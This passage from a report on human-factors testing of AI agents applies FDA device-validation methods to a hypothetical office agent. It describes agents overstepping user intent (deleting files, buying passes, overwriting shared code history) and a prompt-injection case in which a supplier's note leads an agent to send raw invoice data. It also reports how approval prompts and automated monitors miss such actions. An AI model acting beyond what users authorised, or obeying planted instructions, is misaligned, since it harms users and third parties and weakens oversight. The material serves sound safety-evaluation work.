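| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

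High stakes alone don't seem to make people want control. The assignment check was high-stakes but scored much like the low-stakes tasks, probably because the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The email went to another person and couldn't be taken back. Pochampally and colleagues think this combination explains why people wanted more control over the email, but acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

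Most students thought the email was adequate or good. One said it was risky to let OpenClaw send it unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. But given the students' comments about the missing confirmation, authorisation explains why they wanted to be asked better than quality does.

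In the schedule task, eight students had not expected OpenClaw to save the schedule as a file, and one complained that it had "failed to mention" doing so. The file did no harm, but those students had evidently believed that the agent would only reply in the chat. A developer would want to learn about this belief before the agent overwrote an important file.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and novelty may have affected the ratings. The participants were technically skilled students at one university, and they tried only one version of one agent. Their regret also doesn't show what they had expected. They rated how well they understood beforehand what the agent would do, with an average of 3.20 for the email, but the researchers did not check these self-ratings against a prediction. Pausing OpenClaw just before it sent the message and asking "what happens now?" would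 have distinguished the students who expected a preview from those who only wished for one later.

### Whether language models can stand in for participants

Recruiting people for every round is slow, so many developers have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, a common test of this kind, one model plays an airline or shop customer and another plays the customer service agent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had seldom compared simulated users directly with real ones. Two studies from 2026 have since made that comparison by having people play the customer in τ-bench.

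Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulators. They also scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100, based on how it conversed, the agent's success with it and how it rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

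The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. Of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of messages from people. The simulators were also more polite and less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake.

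In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For the Americans, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with people by an average of 15.1 percentage points across levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, but on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. A developer therefore can't correct simulated success rates by subtracting a fixed amount.

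The average gap was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). The agent succeeded less often with the first group as well, so a team that relied on simulated users would have a less accurate picture of how its agent performs for the people it already serves less well.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user caused the failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them more often than simulated users did. Simulated users make too few of the mistakes that formative evaluation is meant to find.

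Better models or prompts may not close the gap. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. When they told one simulator how people differ from models, parts of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues found that narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness, reduced the gap for groups where it was large. Both studies cover customer service, where the user talks to a company's agent rather than supervising one with access to her own files. The human participants were also playing a role, so the gap could be different with real customers.

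There is another reason to doubt that simulated users will find unknown misunderstandings, though it is an inference and not a result of these experiments. The manager expects deleted files to be recoverable because she could recover them in the office software she has used for years. A developer can instruct a model to hold that belief, but only after someone has thought of it. Simulated users are more useful for errors already in the risk table. They can send the office agent hundreds of ambiguous requests overnight to show which ones it acts on without asking. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

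### One round with the office agent

Suppose the developer wants to test its first remedy for "Sort out Thursday's meeting". Following the risk table, the prototype now displays a card showing the intended action and the recipients before it acts. The participants and results in this example are invented.

Six people who manage small offices and don't work for the developer take part. The sandbox calendar contains a Thursday meeting with nine invitees, including two clients. In the scenario, the participant has to be on a building site that day and should use the agent to deal with the meeting. The scenario doesn't include a suggested request, because the participants' own wording is part of the test. Each person types a request, then writes down what the agent may do. Five write that they want to read any message before it goes to a client.

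The card appears with the text "Cancel Thursday 10:00. Message to 9 attendees: ready." and a button below it marked "Continue". The tester pauses the session and asks participants what will happen when they press the button. The same five say the agent will open the message for them to read. When they press it, the agent cancels the meeting and sends the message to all nine attendees.

The log shows that the agent did what the card described and the settings allowed, so this was not an agent failure. The participants had also read the card, since all five could say who would receive the message, and one had remarked on the clients. They understood from the remedy what the agent would do and to whom, but they were wrong about when it would act.

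In the interviews, the tester asks them why they expected to see the message first. Three point to the word "ready", which they took to mean ready to read. The other two mention the session's first task, when they asked the agent to answer a supplier. Sending was switched off then, so the reply opened as a draft, and they assumed the next message would too.

These explanations require different changes, so the developer needs to know whether the card misleads people by itself. The team repeats the test with six new participants, leaving out the supplier task and keeping the card the same. Four of them still expect to read the message first. They never saw an earlier draft, so it can't have misled them. The draft may have added to the confusion in the first group, but a difference of one person between groups of six is too small to show whether it did.

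The team can now correct the table. The cause listed beside "State the task" was "Nothing shows which reading the agent will act on". For the new prototype, the team changes it to "The card shows 'ready' but does not show that 'Continue' sends the message". The severity stays at 3 because two clients still receive a cancellation that nobody reviewed. The team also adds an unforeseen error. A user who has seen one message open as a draft expects the next one to do the same, even though the sending permission has changed in between.

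## Changing the design, adding safeguards or warning the user

The card in the prototype misled people who had read it. Rewording its button is one possible remedy, but a device engineer would consider others first. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks risk controls by preference and effectiveness. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives the ranking with examples:

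1. Safe design: the maker removes the hazard, for example by shaping a connector so that it cannot fit the wrong component, or by taking out a feature that people select by mistake.
2. Protective measures: the maker adds a guard, an interlock that blocks a dangerous operation, an alert such as a low-battery signal, or a screen that warns the user before a step.
3. Information for safety: the maker puts cautions in the manual and trains users to avoid the error.

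The order reflects how much each control depends on the user. A connector that won't fit the wrong port protects a tired nurse who has never opened the manual, while a caution protects her only if she reads it, remembers it and acts on it. The FDA adds that the manual may not be at hand and that people forget their training over time. Makers normally combine controls because any one may be only partly effective. Unless a design change removes the error completely, the FDA wants the labelling and any training to address it too. Emergo by UL reports that the August 2026 revision kept this preference for design.

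### The ranking applied to Thursday's meeting

For an agent, safe design means withholding a capability or making its effects reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour drafts, dry runs (which show what an action would do without doing it), deletion to a recycle bin, and work done in stages. Protective measures include previews, approval prompts, spending limits and automatic checks. Information for users includes documentation, warnings and onboarding.

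All three could address the error in which the manager types "Sort out Thursday's meeting" and the agent cancels it.

| Kind of control | What the developer changes | What the manager still has to do | New problem it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The agent can only prepare cancellations and messages to outsiders as drafts | Open the draft and send it | She forgets the draft, and the clients turn up |
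| Protective measure | A card shows the full message and all nine recipients above a button marked "Cancel meeting and send now" | Read the card every time | She gets used to pressing the button |
| Information | The setup guide explains that the agent sends messages unseen when sending is switched on | Read the guide and remember it weeks later | The developer treats the problem as solved |

The draft is the strongest control here because the clients receive nothing until the manager acts, but it makes the agent less useful because she has to finish the job herself. A developer could limit this drawback by letting the agent email colleagues directly and restricting only messages to outsiders. Holding each message for ten minutes would be more convenient than a draft, but it would protect the manager only if she looked at her phone in time. She might never see the setup guide, because the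 office administrator connected the accounts.

The FDA's examples class warning screens as protective measures, so an approval prompt, the usual safeguard for agents, ranks above a line in a manual. But like the manual, a prompt works only if the user reads and understands it, and the user must also be willing to refuse. An interlock blocks a command whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

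Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably routine. It would be more useful to know how people respond to harmful requests.

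Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six that auto mode missed, so adding human review after the automatic check would have raised the total to 943.

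Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts. Its testers had none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their own work might check more carefully. But many real oversteps are not as obviously dangerous as the planted commands were.

People did better in Yan's simulated day, where those asked about every action blocked 60% of the oversteps. But 12 of the 34 people in that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. People in the group also had advantages over Anthropic's testers, since supervising was their only job and all their decisions together took about two and a half minutes.

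Supervising an agent can also help people with some hazards they handle badly alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks by themselves and eight while overseeing the agent Operator, on interfaces designed to manipulate them. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

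### What a prompt has to show

Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show where the contents came from. The calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment while moving a meeting poses the same problem.

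The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
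| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may also have helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 either way. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly as the prompts became more detailed, so part of the improvement could come from people refusing more requests overall.

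Even with the best prompt, about a quarter of the harmful requests got through, in a test where every second request was harmful. An office manager might go weeks without seeing a harmful request, so she would probably look less closely. The results still support showing her own words, "Sort out Thursday's meeting, I can't make it", on the meeting card beside the full message and the list of recipients, so that she can compare her request with what the agent is about to do.

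### The cost of asking too often

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The difference is consistent with habituation but does not measure how much any one person's attention declined.

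Practitioners also report approving permission requests without reading them carefully. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. The share who said they read carefully is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, although the two groups did different work.

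Careful reading also takes time. If the office agent asked for approval 40 times a day, the manager would spend about 11 minutes a day on the shortest of Hossain and colleagues' prompts, at their participants' median speed, or about 22 minutes on the one that worked best. Some people save this time by removing the safeguard. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

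Prompting users less often doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the 10 actions that a model had picked out for review blocked no more of the oversteps than people who saw all 18. A session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts might appear only over days or weeks. So far, the main reasons to cut routine requests are that it saves time and keeps users from turning off all the prompts.

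A developer who reduces the number of approval requests must decide which to keep. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so users are more likely to read prompts for those actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* proposes keeping confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. The office agent has only six consequential actions, and its developer can mark emailing outsiders, sharing and permanent deletion in advance as needing confirmation. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that the user is tired. If the manager approves ten messages in a row, the agent should still ask before sending the eleventh.

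### Letting a model decide when to stop

Some products rely on the agent to pause when something looks wrong. *SEAM* (2026) tested how reliable that judgement is by replaying an agent's booking tasks up to the page where the next click would confirm a harmful booking. The agent then either continued as usual or first had to answer whether the action should go ahead as it stood. Asking this question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

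The agent answered "stop" in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the relevant fact was on the site record in front of it, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact several screens earlier in an email. Agents, like people, therefore have trouble recognizing harms that become visible only by connecting separate steps, and a prompt that appears only when the agent has doubts will often fail to appear.

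Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence it. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real Claude Code actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of these and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took an instruction to clean up a set of proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An instruction such as "Sort out Thursday's meeting" could be misread in the same way.

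Unlike a person answering prompts, an automatic check of this kind does not tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. But the check protects people from the agent's mistakes without correcting their mistaken beliefs about how the agent works. A manager who expects to see every message before it goes out will still expect that, and will be wrong when the check lets one through. Anthropic wrote that someone who reviewed every action carefully could lose protection by switching to the early version.

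### Whether reviewing a plan helps

A plan gives the user one thing to review instead of dozens, and people seem to engage with it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. But a rejection may just mean that the user prefers another approach, so the figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, some could approve or correct each step during the run, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

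Editing helped slightly with one flawed plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and separately sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into a single step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The task always failed when participants could not edit the plan, and succeeded only 10–13% of the time when they could.

Editing also damaged correct plans. For a task about setting alarms, it cut the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. It didn't help people judge which plans to trust, either. On the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group judged correctly whether the plan would work, and most people trusted a plan that looked plausible. People who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration.

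Approving individual steps clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could correct the agent as it went. Approving the plan could not have prevented this error because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. If the office agent's plan reads "tell the attendees", the manager can't see from it that the agent has the wrong client's address.

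The study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, and an unfamiliar editing format that probably caused some of the damage. Current agents write better plans, so review is less necessary on average. But a flawed plan can still look plausible, and the participants mostly trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

Plans can also help users clarify their instructions, a use that the experiment did not measure. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers draft plans together with their agents because agents left alone often fill gaps in the instructions wrongly. If the agent asked "Cancel the meeting, move it, or send someone in your place?" while drafting the plan, the manager could settle what she meant before the agent acted. Answering that question is easier than spotting an error in a finished plan, which requires her to know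 what a correct one looks like.

### What evidence a warning needs

If a device maker's final test reveals serious use errors and the maker responds by rewriting the instructions or promising "additional training", it must give the FDA test data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The FDA also rejects promises to correct a fixable design flaw in a later version. It wants makers to test every control, whatever its rank, to confirm that it addresses the hazard and doesn't introduce a new one.

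Developers of general-purpose agents have no such rule to follow, but applying the FDA's shows that some common advice has little evidence behind it. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic recommends that users still review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems, but it also reports that 86% of testers approved a dangerous command when asked to review it. Engineers responsible for a live system may well be more careful than paid testers. Under the FDA's rule, Anthropic would have to show that they are before it could count the recommendation as a risk control.

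A warning to check the agent's work would also have to tell people what to look at, and the developer would need evidence that they then looked at it. The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent flaw. Their confidence stayed about the same whether or not they had found the defects.

Suppose the office agent's developer adds this sentence to its setup guide: "When sending is switched on, the agent may send messages without showing them to you." The FDA's rule would require more than a survey in which people call the sentence clear:

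- **Realistic reading.** The FDA lets test participants use the instructions as they choose and does not allow testers to tell them to read anything. Managers who would never see the guide in their own offices should not receive it in the test.
- **A delay.** Because training fades, the FDA wants time to pass between training and testing, from an hour to a day or more. The manager's permission was weeks old when the agent used it, so a delay of an hour would prove little.
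- **A change in behaviour.** Participants should switch sending off, or ask for a draft, more often than people who never had the guide. Repeating the sentence correctly is not enough.
- **No new harm.** Participants should still let the agent send the messages they want sent. A warning that frightens people into refusing everything would reduce unwanted email and make the agent useless.

If the sentence fails this test, the developer must return to the card or the draft, because printing the sentence in bold won't solve the problem. The draft also needs testing, because participants may leave the cancellation in the drafts folder. They would avoid the original error, but two clients would still arrive on Thursday for a meeting that the manager can't attend.

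## Summative evaluation: testing the finished agent with its intended users

Once formative rounds and risk controls have settled the design, the maker tests the whole finished product in a summative evaluation. The requirements for this evaluation come from the FDA's 2016 guidance. According to Emergo by UL, the August 2026 revision left them essentially unchanged.

### What the FDA asks for, and why

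| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The maker tests the final design, including its labels and instructions | Results from a prototype don't carry over directly to a different interface |
| Conditions resemble actual use, with poor light, alarms or competing work where these matter | Results from an unrealistic setting may not apply outside it |
| Participants attempt every critical task, including rare ones | People can cause serious harm with a function they seldom use |
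| At least 15 people from each distinct user group take part | Different groups make different errors, and small samples miss problems |
| The maker's employees stay out, unless only employees will use the product | Their involvement could bias the results |
| Participants get the training that customers would get, some time before the test | Better or fresher training would hide errors |
| Participants don't think aloud, and testers don't help | People who explain themselves or get hints behave differently |
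| Testers observe first and interview afterwards | People don't always notice their own errors |
| Testers ask knowledge questions about anything they can't observe | A person can behave correctly and still hold a dangerous belief |
| Testers record close calls, repeated attempts and confusion | The next user may not recover in time |
| The maker finds the root cause of each error | It has to know which part of the interface to change |
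| The maker justifies any serious risk that remains | No device is free of error, but some makers could stop improving too early |

The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients who use the same pump therefore count as two groups, and the maker needs at least 30 participants.

Before the test, the maker must define success for each task and decide how many times each participant will use the device. Someone using a public defibrillator gets one attempt in real life, so the FDA wants one attempt in the test. For a device that people learn through repeated use, several attempts may be appropriate. Testers should time a task only if speed matters to the patient.

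A hypothetical case from the FDA shows why testers need both observation and interviews. Three participants start to purge an infusion line (flush it with fluid) before disconnecting it from the patient. Testers see the error but can't tell why the participants made it. In interviews, the three say the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error report the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

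### A digital pill and 17 patients

*A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* (Baumgartner, Buffkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that followed most of these requirements. The product is a capsule with a sensor that sends a signal after the patient swallows it. A reader on a lanyard relays the signal to a phone app, so a doctor can see whether the patient took the medicine. The researchers worked for the manufacturer, etectRx, and for a firm that hosted the test.

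An outside company recruited 17 people aged 27 to 74 who regularly took prescription medicines. One was quadriplegic and came with his caregiver. Participants had 40 minutes of training, matching what customers would get, and then left for at least an hour without materials. When they returned, they worked through 12 scenarios in a room set up like a home, where they only pretended to swallow the capsules. The printed instructions were within reach, but nobody told participants to read them.

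Participants completed 196 of 201 scenarios (97.5%), including 151 (75.1% of the total) without any error. However, the paper's breakdown by scenario adds up to 195 completions, which leaves six failures rather than five. Four of the six were wrong answers to knowledge questions. Three of those concerned the reader's red light, which some participants thought meant they should put the reader on its charging pad.

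The fourth wrong answer was more worrying. Testers asked what participants would do if they couldn't remember whether they had taken the day's capsule. One said they would take another, because they were sure they wouldn't forget and could record the dose by hand. When the next question paired the capsule with a medicine, the same person said they would call their doctor instead. Watching this participant pretend to swallow capsules might not have revealed that they would take another when unsure.

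Several people swallowed the capsule before putting on the reader. These were close calls, because they put the reader on within a minute and it has about 30 minutes to detect a capsule. In later scenarios everyone remembered the right order. All 16 people interviewed at the end said they could use the system safely, including at least two who had misunderstood the red light until a tester pointed them to the guide.

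The team reviewed every error and concluded that the design needed no changes. The FDA cleared the system in 2019 after a review that included these results. But Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that patients would normally use the system over long periods, while the test covered a few pretend doses in an hour.

### A protocol for the office agent

The architecture practice's agent can be tested in the same way. The protocol and results here are invented. The final product includes the risk controls from the earlier analysis: the agent opens only the folders a user picks, its permissions end with the job, files it removes go to a recoverable folder, and a stop button ends the run. Before the agent contacts anyone outside the firm, a card shows the full message and the recipients above a button labelled with the action.

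The developer recruits 15 managers, who delegate work to the agent, and 15 administrators, who connect its accounts and set its permissions. The two groups do different tasks, so they can make different errors. Both include people who have used agents and people who have used only chatbots, and none of the participants work for the developer.

Administrators can consult the setup guide. Managers receive no training, because a real manager would probably start using the agent after someone else had set it up. They use a phone and mark up a paper floor plan while the agent works.

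| User and scenario | Critical task | What testers arrange | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator: let the agent file site photographs | Connect accounts | The drive also holds the payroll folder | The agent can open only the photographs |
| Administrator: let it send this month's invoice reminders | Set permissions | The settings also offer permanent permission | Permission ends with the reminders |
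| Manager: get a colleague to take her place on Thursday | State the task | The card proposes cancelling the meeting | No client receives a cancellation |
| Manager: clear old files from a finished project | Review the plan | Six signed drawings are among the 214 files | The drawings stay, or she restores them during the session |
| Manager: move a meeting that clashes with a private appointment | Approve | The email mentions the medical appointment | Nobody receives that detail |
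| Manager: rearrange site visits | Monitor | The agent pauses and sends a question to her phone | She answers within ten minutes, before the contractor's deadline |
| Manager: remind clients about unpaid invoices | Stop | The agent starts writing to clients who have paid | The run ends before the third wrong message |
| Manager: send a builder the corrected drawing of a load-bearing wall | Check the result | The report says "corrected", but the linked email contains the old drawing | She notices before telling the builder to start |

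Checking the result counts as critical here because an error could threaten someone's safety. Testers time only the site visits and invoice reminders, because those are the tasks where a late response causes harm.

Five of the six manager scenarios contain a planted fault, so the developer adds eight ordinary tasks, such as booking a room, to make the faults less predictable. The 14 tasks won't fit comfortably into one sitting. The FDA lets makers spread a long list of critical tasks over several sessions, and here a gap of a few days also gives participants time to forget what they allowed the agent to do.

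After the scenarios, testers ask each manager four knowledge questions and compare the answers with the agent's actual settings:

1. What can the agent open on your shared drive at the moment?
2. When can it send an email that you haven't read?
3. What happens to a job when you close the app?
4. How would you get back a file that the agent had removed?

The questions are open and neutral, as the FDA advises. A question such as "Does the agent keep working after you close the app?" would hint at the answer. The testers interview the participant last, asking first about the product as a whole and then about every error the testers saw, whether or not the participant noticed it.

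### One failure, analysed

In the invoice scenario, 13 of the 15 managers pressed the stop button before the third wrong message. The other two typed "stop" into the chat. The agent read their messages only after finishing the batch, and by then 12 clients had received a demand for money they had already paid. The harm is level 3 because it falls on outsiders.

One of the two managers said she told the agent everything else by typing. The other had looked for a button but couldn't see one. Testers replayed the recordings and found that the phone's keyboard covered the stop button whenever someone was typing. A manager who succeeded had the same problem and found the button only after she closed the keyboard, so the team recorded a close call.

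The root cause is that the agent accepts messages during a run but doesn't act on them until a batch ends, while the screen hides the stop button, which works immediately. The developer moves the button above the keyboard and makes the software end the run when someone types "stop", without waiting for the model to read the message. The second change could make a message such as "ask Tom to stop by the site office" end a job by accident, so the next test includes a similar request. That test can focus on stopping and anything else the change affects, since the FDA doesn't require makers to repeat the parts of a test that a change doesn't affect.

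Even the managers who pressed the button in time let one or two wrong messages through. Holding each outside message for ten seconds might prevent the harm, so the developer has to try the delay, or show why it would be impractical, before calling this a residual risk.

Another manager approved the removal of the signed drawings and told the interviewer, "I assumed you'd made these files up." The FDA allows makers to classify an error as a test artifact if the test caused it. In its example, a participant doesn't check an expiry date because he doesn't expect a test to include expired parts. Too many such explanations suggest that the test was unrealistic and that the maker should repeat it. The developer should therefore make the invented files more convincing before dismissing the manager's error.

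### What 15 people can reveal

Suppose each participant has the same probability *p* of making a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that one participant avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so testers have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of seeing the error at least once. *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a presentation by Israelski, a human factors director at the drug company AbbVie, gives the results for a range of values.

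| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 people | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 63% |

A test with 15 people will probably reveal an error that one user in ten would make, and will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. If a product has several such errors, the test is less likely to reveal them all. For example, if each of seven critical tasks had an independent error that 5% of users would make, the test would have a 54% chance of revealing any particular error, but only about a 1% chance (0.54^7) of revealing all seven.

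The same formula shows that a small test without errors proves little. If 18% of users would make an error, 15 participants would still all avoid it in about 5% of tests, because 0.82 to the power of 15 is about 0.05. So if 15 participants make no errors, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 18%. They would need 59 participants without an error to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Israelski estimates that studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

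Observed failures are equally poor estimates of a rate. Two of the 15 managers (13%) failed to stop the agent, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 40%. The developer can learn from the test that the keyboard hides the button, but has no basis for telling customers that 87% of managers will stop the agent in time.

### Where the number 15 comes from

Makers want to limit the cost of testing, while regulators want evidence that represents the whole range of users. In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues identify the number of participants as a key issue in this conflict.

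The FDA's minimum relies on *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003), which challenged a common belief that five participants are enough. Sixty people with different levels of experience tested a time-sheet program. Faulkner drew random groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group found. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the group to 30 added only two percentage points to the average.

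Faulkner could base these percentages only on problems that at least one of the 60 people had encountered, so a problem that all of them missed doesn't lower any group's score. The product was also ordinary office software, and its users could make mistakes without injuring anyone.

In *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* (2013), Schmettow, Vos and Schraagen tested a prototype pump with 34 intensive-care nurses and anaesthetists. They found problems more slowly than much of the literature had predicted and concluded that makers probably need larger samples. In *Quantitative and Efficient Usability Testing in High Risk System Development* (2011), a thesis on a prototype infusion pump, Vos estimated that testing with 34 participants had found about 80% of the problems. The estimate rose to 90% after Vos removed findings that weren't real usability problems.

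Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020) later reanalysed the pump data with a different statistical model in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*. They estimated that the pump had 120 to 122 problems, of which the 34 users had found 107. They attribute the slow discovery to differences between problems, since nearly every user meets some of them and hardly any user meets others. If every problem had the typical detection rate of 13.6%, 15 users would find 89% of them. Allowing for the variation they estimated reduces this to about 76%, because additional users keep meeting the same obvious problems.

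They also reanalysed a test of an integrated office system, a product closer to the architecture practice's agent. Its 15 participants had found 145 problems, but the two best models gave estimated totals of 382 and 449. By those estimates, a test of the minimum size had revealed about a third of the problems. The estimates are uncertain, and the higher one has a range of 256 to 1,301. Vandewalle and colleagues recommend at least 20 participants for a validation test, but don't regard that as a "magic number". They advise testers to re-estimate the number of undiscovered problems after each new participant.

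These studies counted problems of every size, while a summative evaluation concentrates on a short list of critical tasks where testers already know what to look for. This should make serious errors easier to spot when they happen. But after several rounds of redesign, the remaining errors should happen less often, so they are less likely to appear in a test with 15 people.

Some researchers still use fewer people. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin used a pump in a simulated intensive care unit. The researchers justified the number with earlier work suggesting that 5 to 8 people find 80–90% of problems. According to an abstract on IVTeam, the nurses had difficulty with 79 operations, came close to an error in 9 and failed in 36, yet generally found the pump user-friendly. A dozen people can reveal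 many common problems, but we can't tell from these counts how many rare ones they missed.

### The FDA's reply

The FDA agrees that no formula can give the correct sample size. The usual formulas assume that every participant is equally likely to encounter a problem, that testers know this probability, and that encountering one problem doesn't affect the chance of encountering another. The agency considers all three assumptions unrealistic and calls 15 participants a "practical minimum", though some devices may need more.

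Its main reply is that validation is qualitative, so a single error can show testers what to change. The agency therefore doesn't accept meeting a target such as "90% of users will program the pump within five minutes" as proof of safety. According to Israelski, manufacturers had tried to exploit such targets by reporting that they had beaten them without explaining the remaining failures.

That is a good reason to reject numerical pass marks, but testers still can't analyse an error that nobody made. Interviews help because people often notice a confusing screen without making a mistake. Suppose 5% of users would make an error and another 10% would avoid it but mention the confusion. With 15 participants, the chance of at least one error or report of confusion is 91%, compared with 54% for at least one error. Israelski judges that 45 to 90 participants, questioned extensively, have a "decent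 chance" of revealing critical errors.

Interviews help less with an agent, because users aren't confused by many of their mistaken beliefs about it. A manager who thinks that closing the app stops the agent has no difficulty to report. The knowledge questions are more useful, since every participant has to answer them. If 30% of managers hold that belief but only 5% would act on it during the test, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 15 participants will reveal it in their answers.

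### Why testers plant faults

Some harms occur only when the agent makes an error and the user misses it, so they are rarer than either event alone. Suppose the office agent attaches the wrong drawing in 2% of runs and half of managers would fail to notice. The builder would then receive the wrong drawing in 1% of runs (0.02 × 0.5).

If 15 managers each do the task once with the live agent, testers have only a 14% chance of seeing a manager miss a wrong drawing. In 74% of such tests, the agent wouldn't make the error, and testers would learn nothing about whether managers check attachments. Having each manager do the task five times would raise the chance of seeing a miss to 53%, but would require 75 runs.

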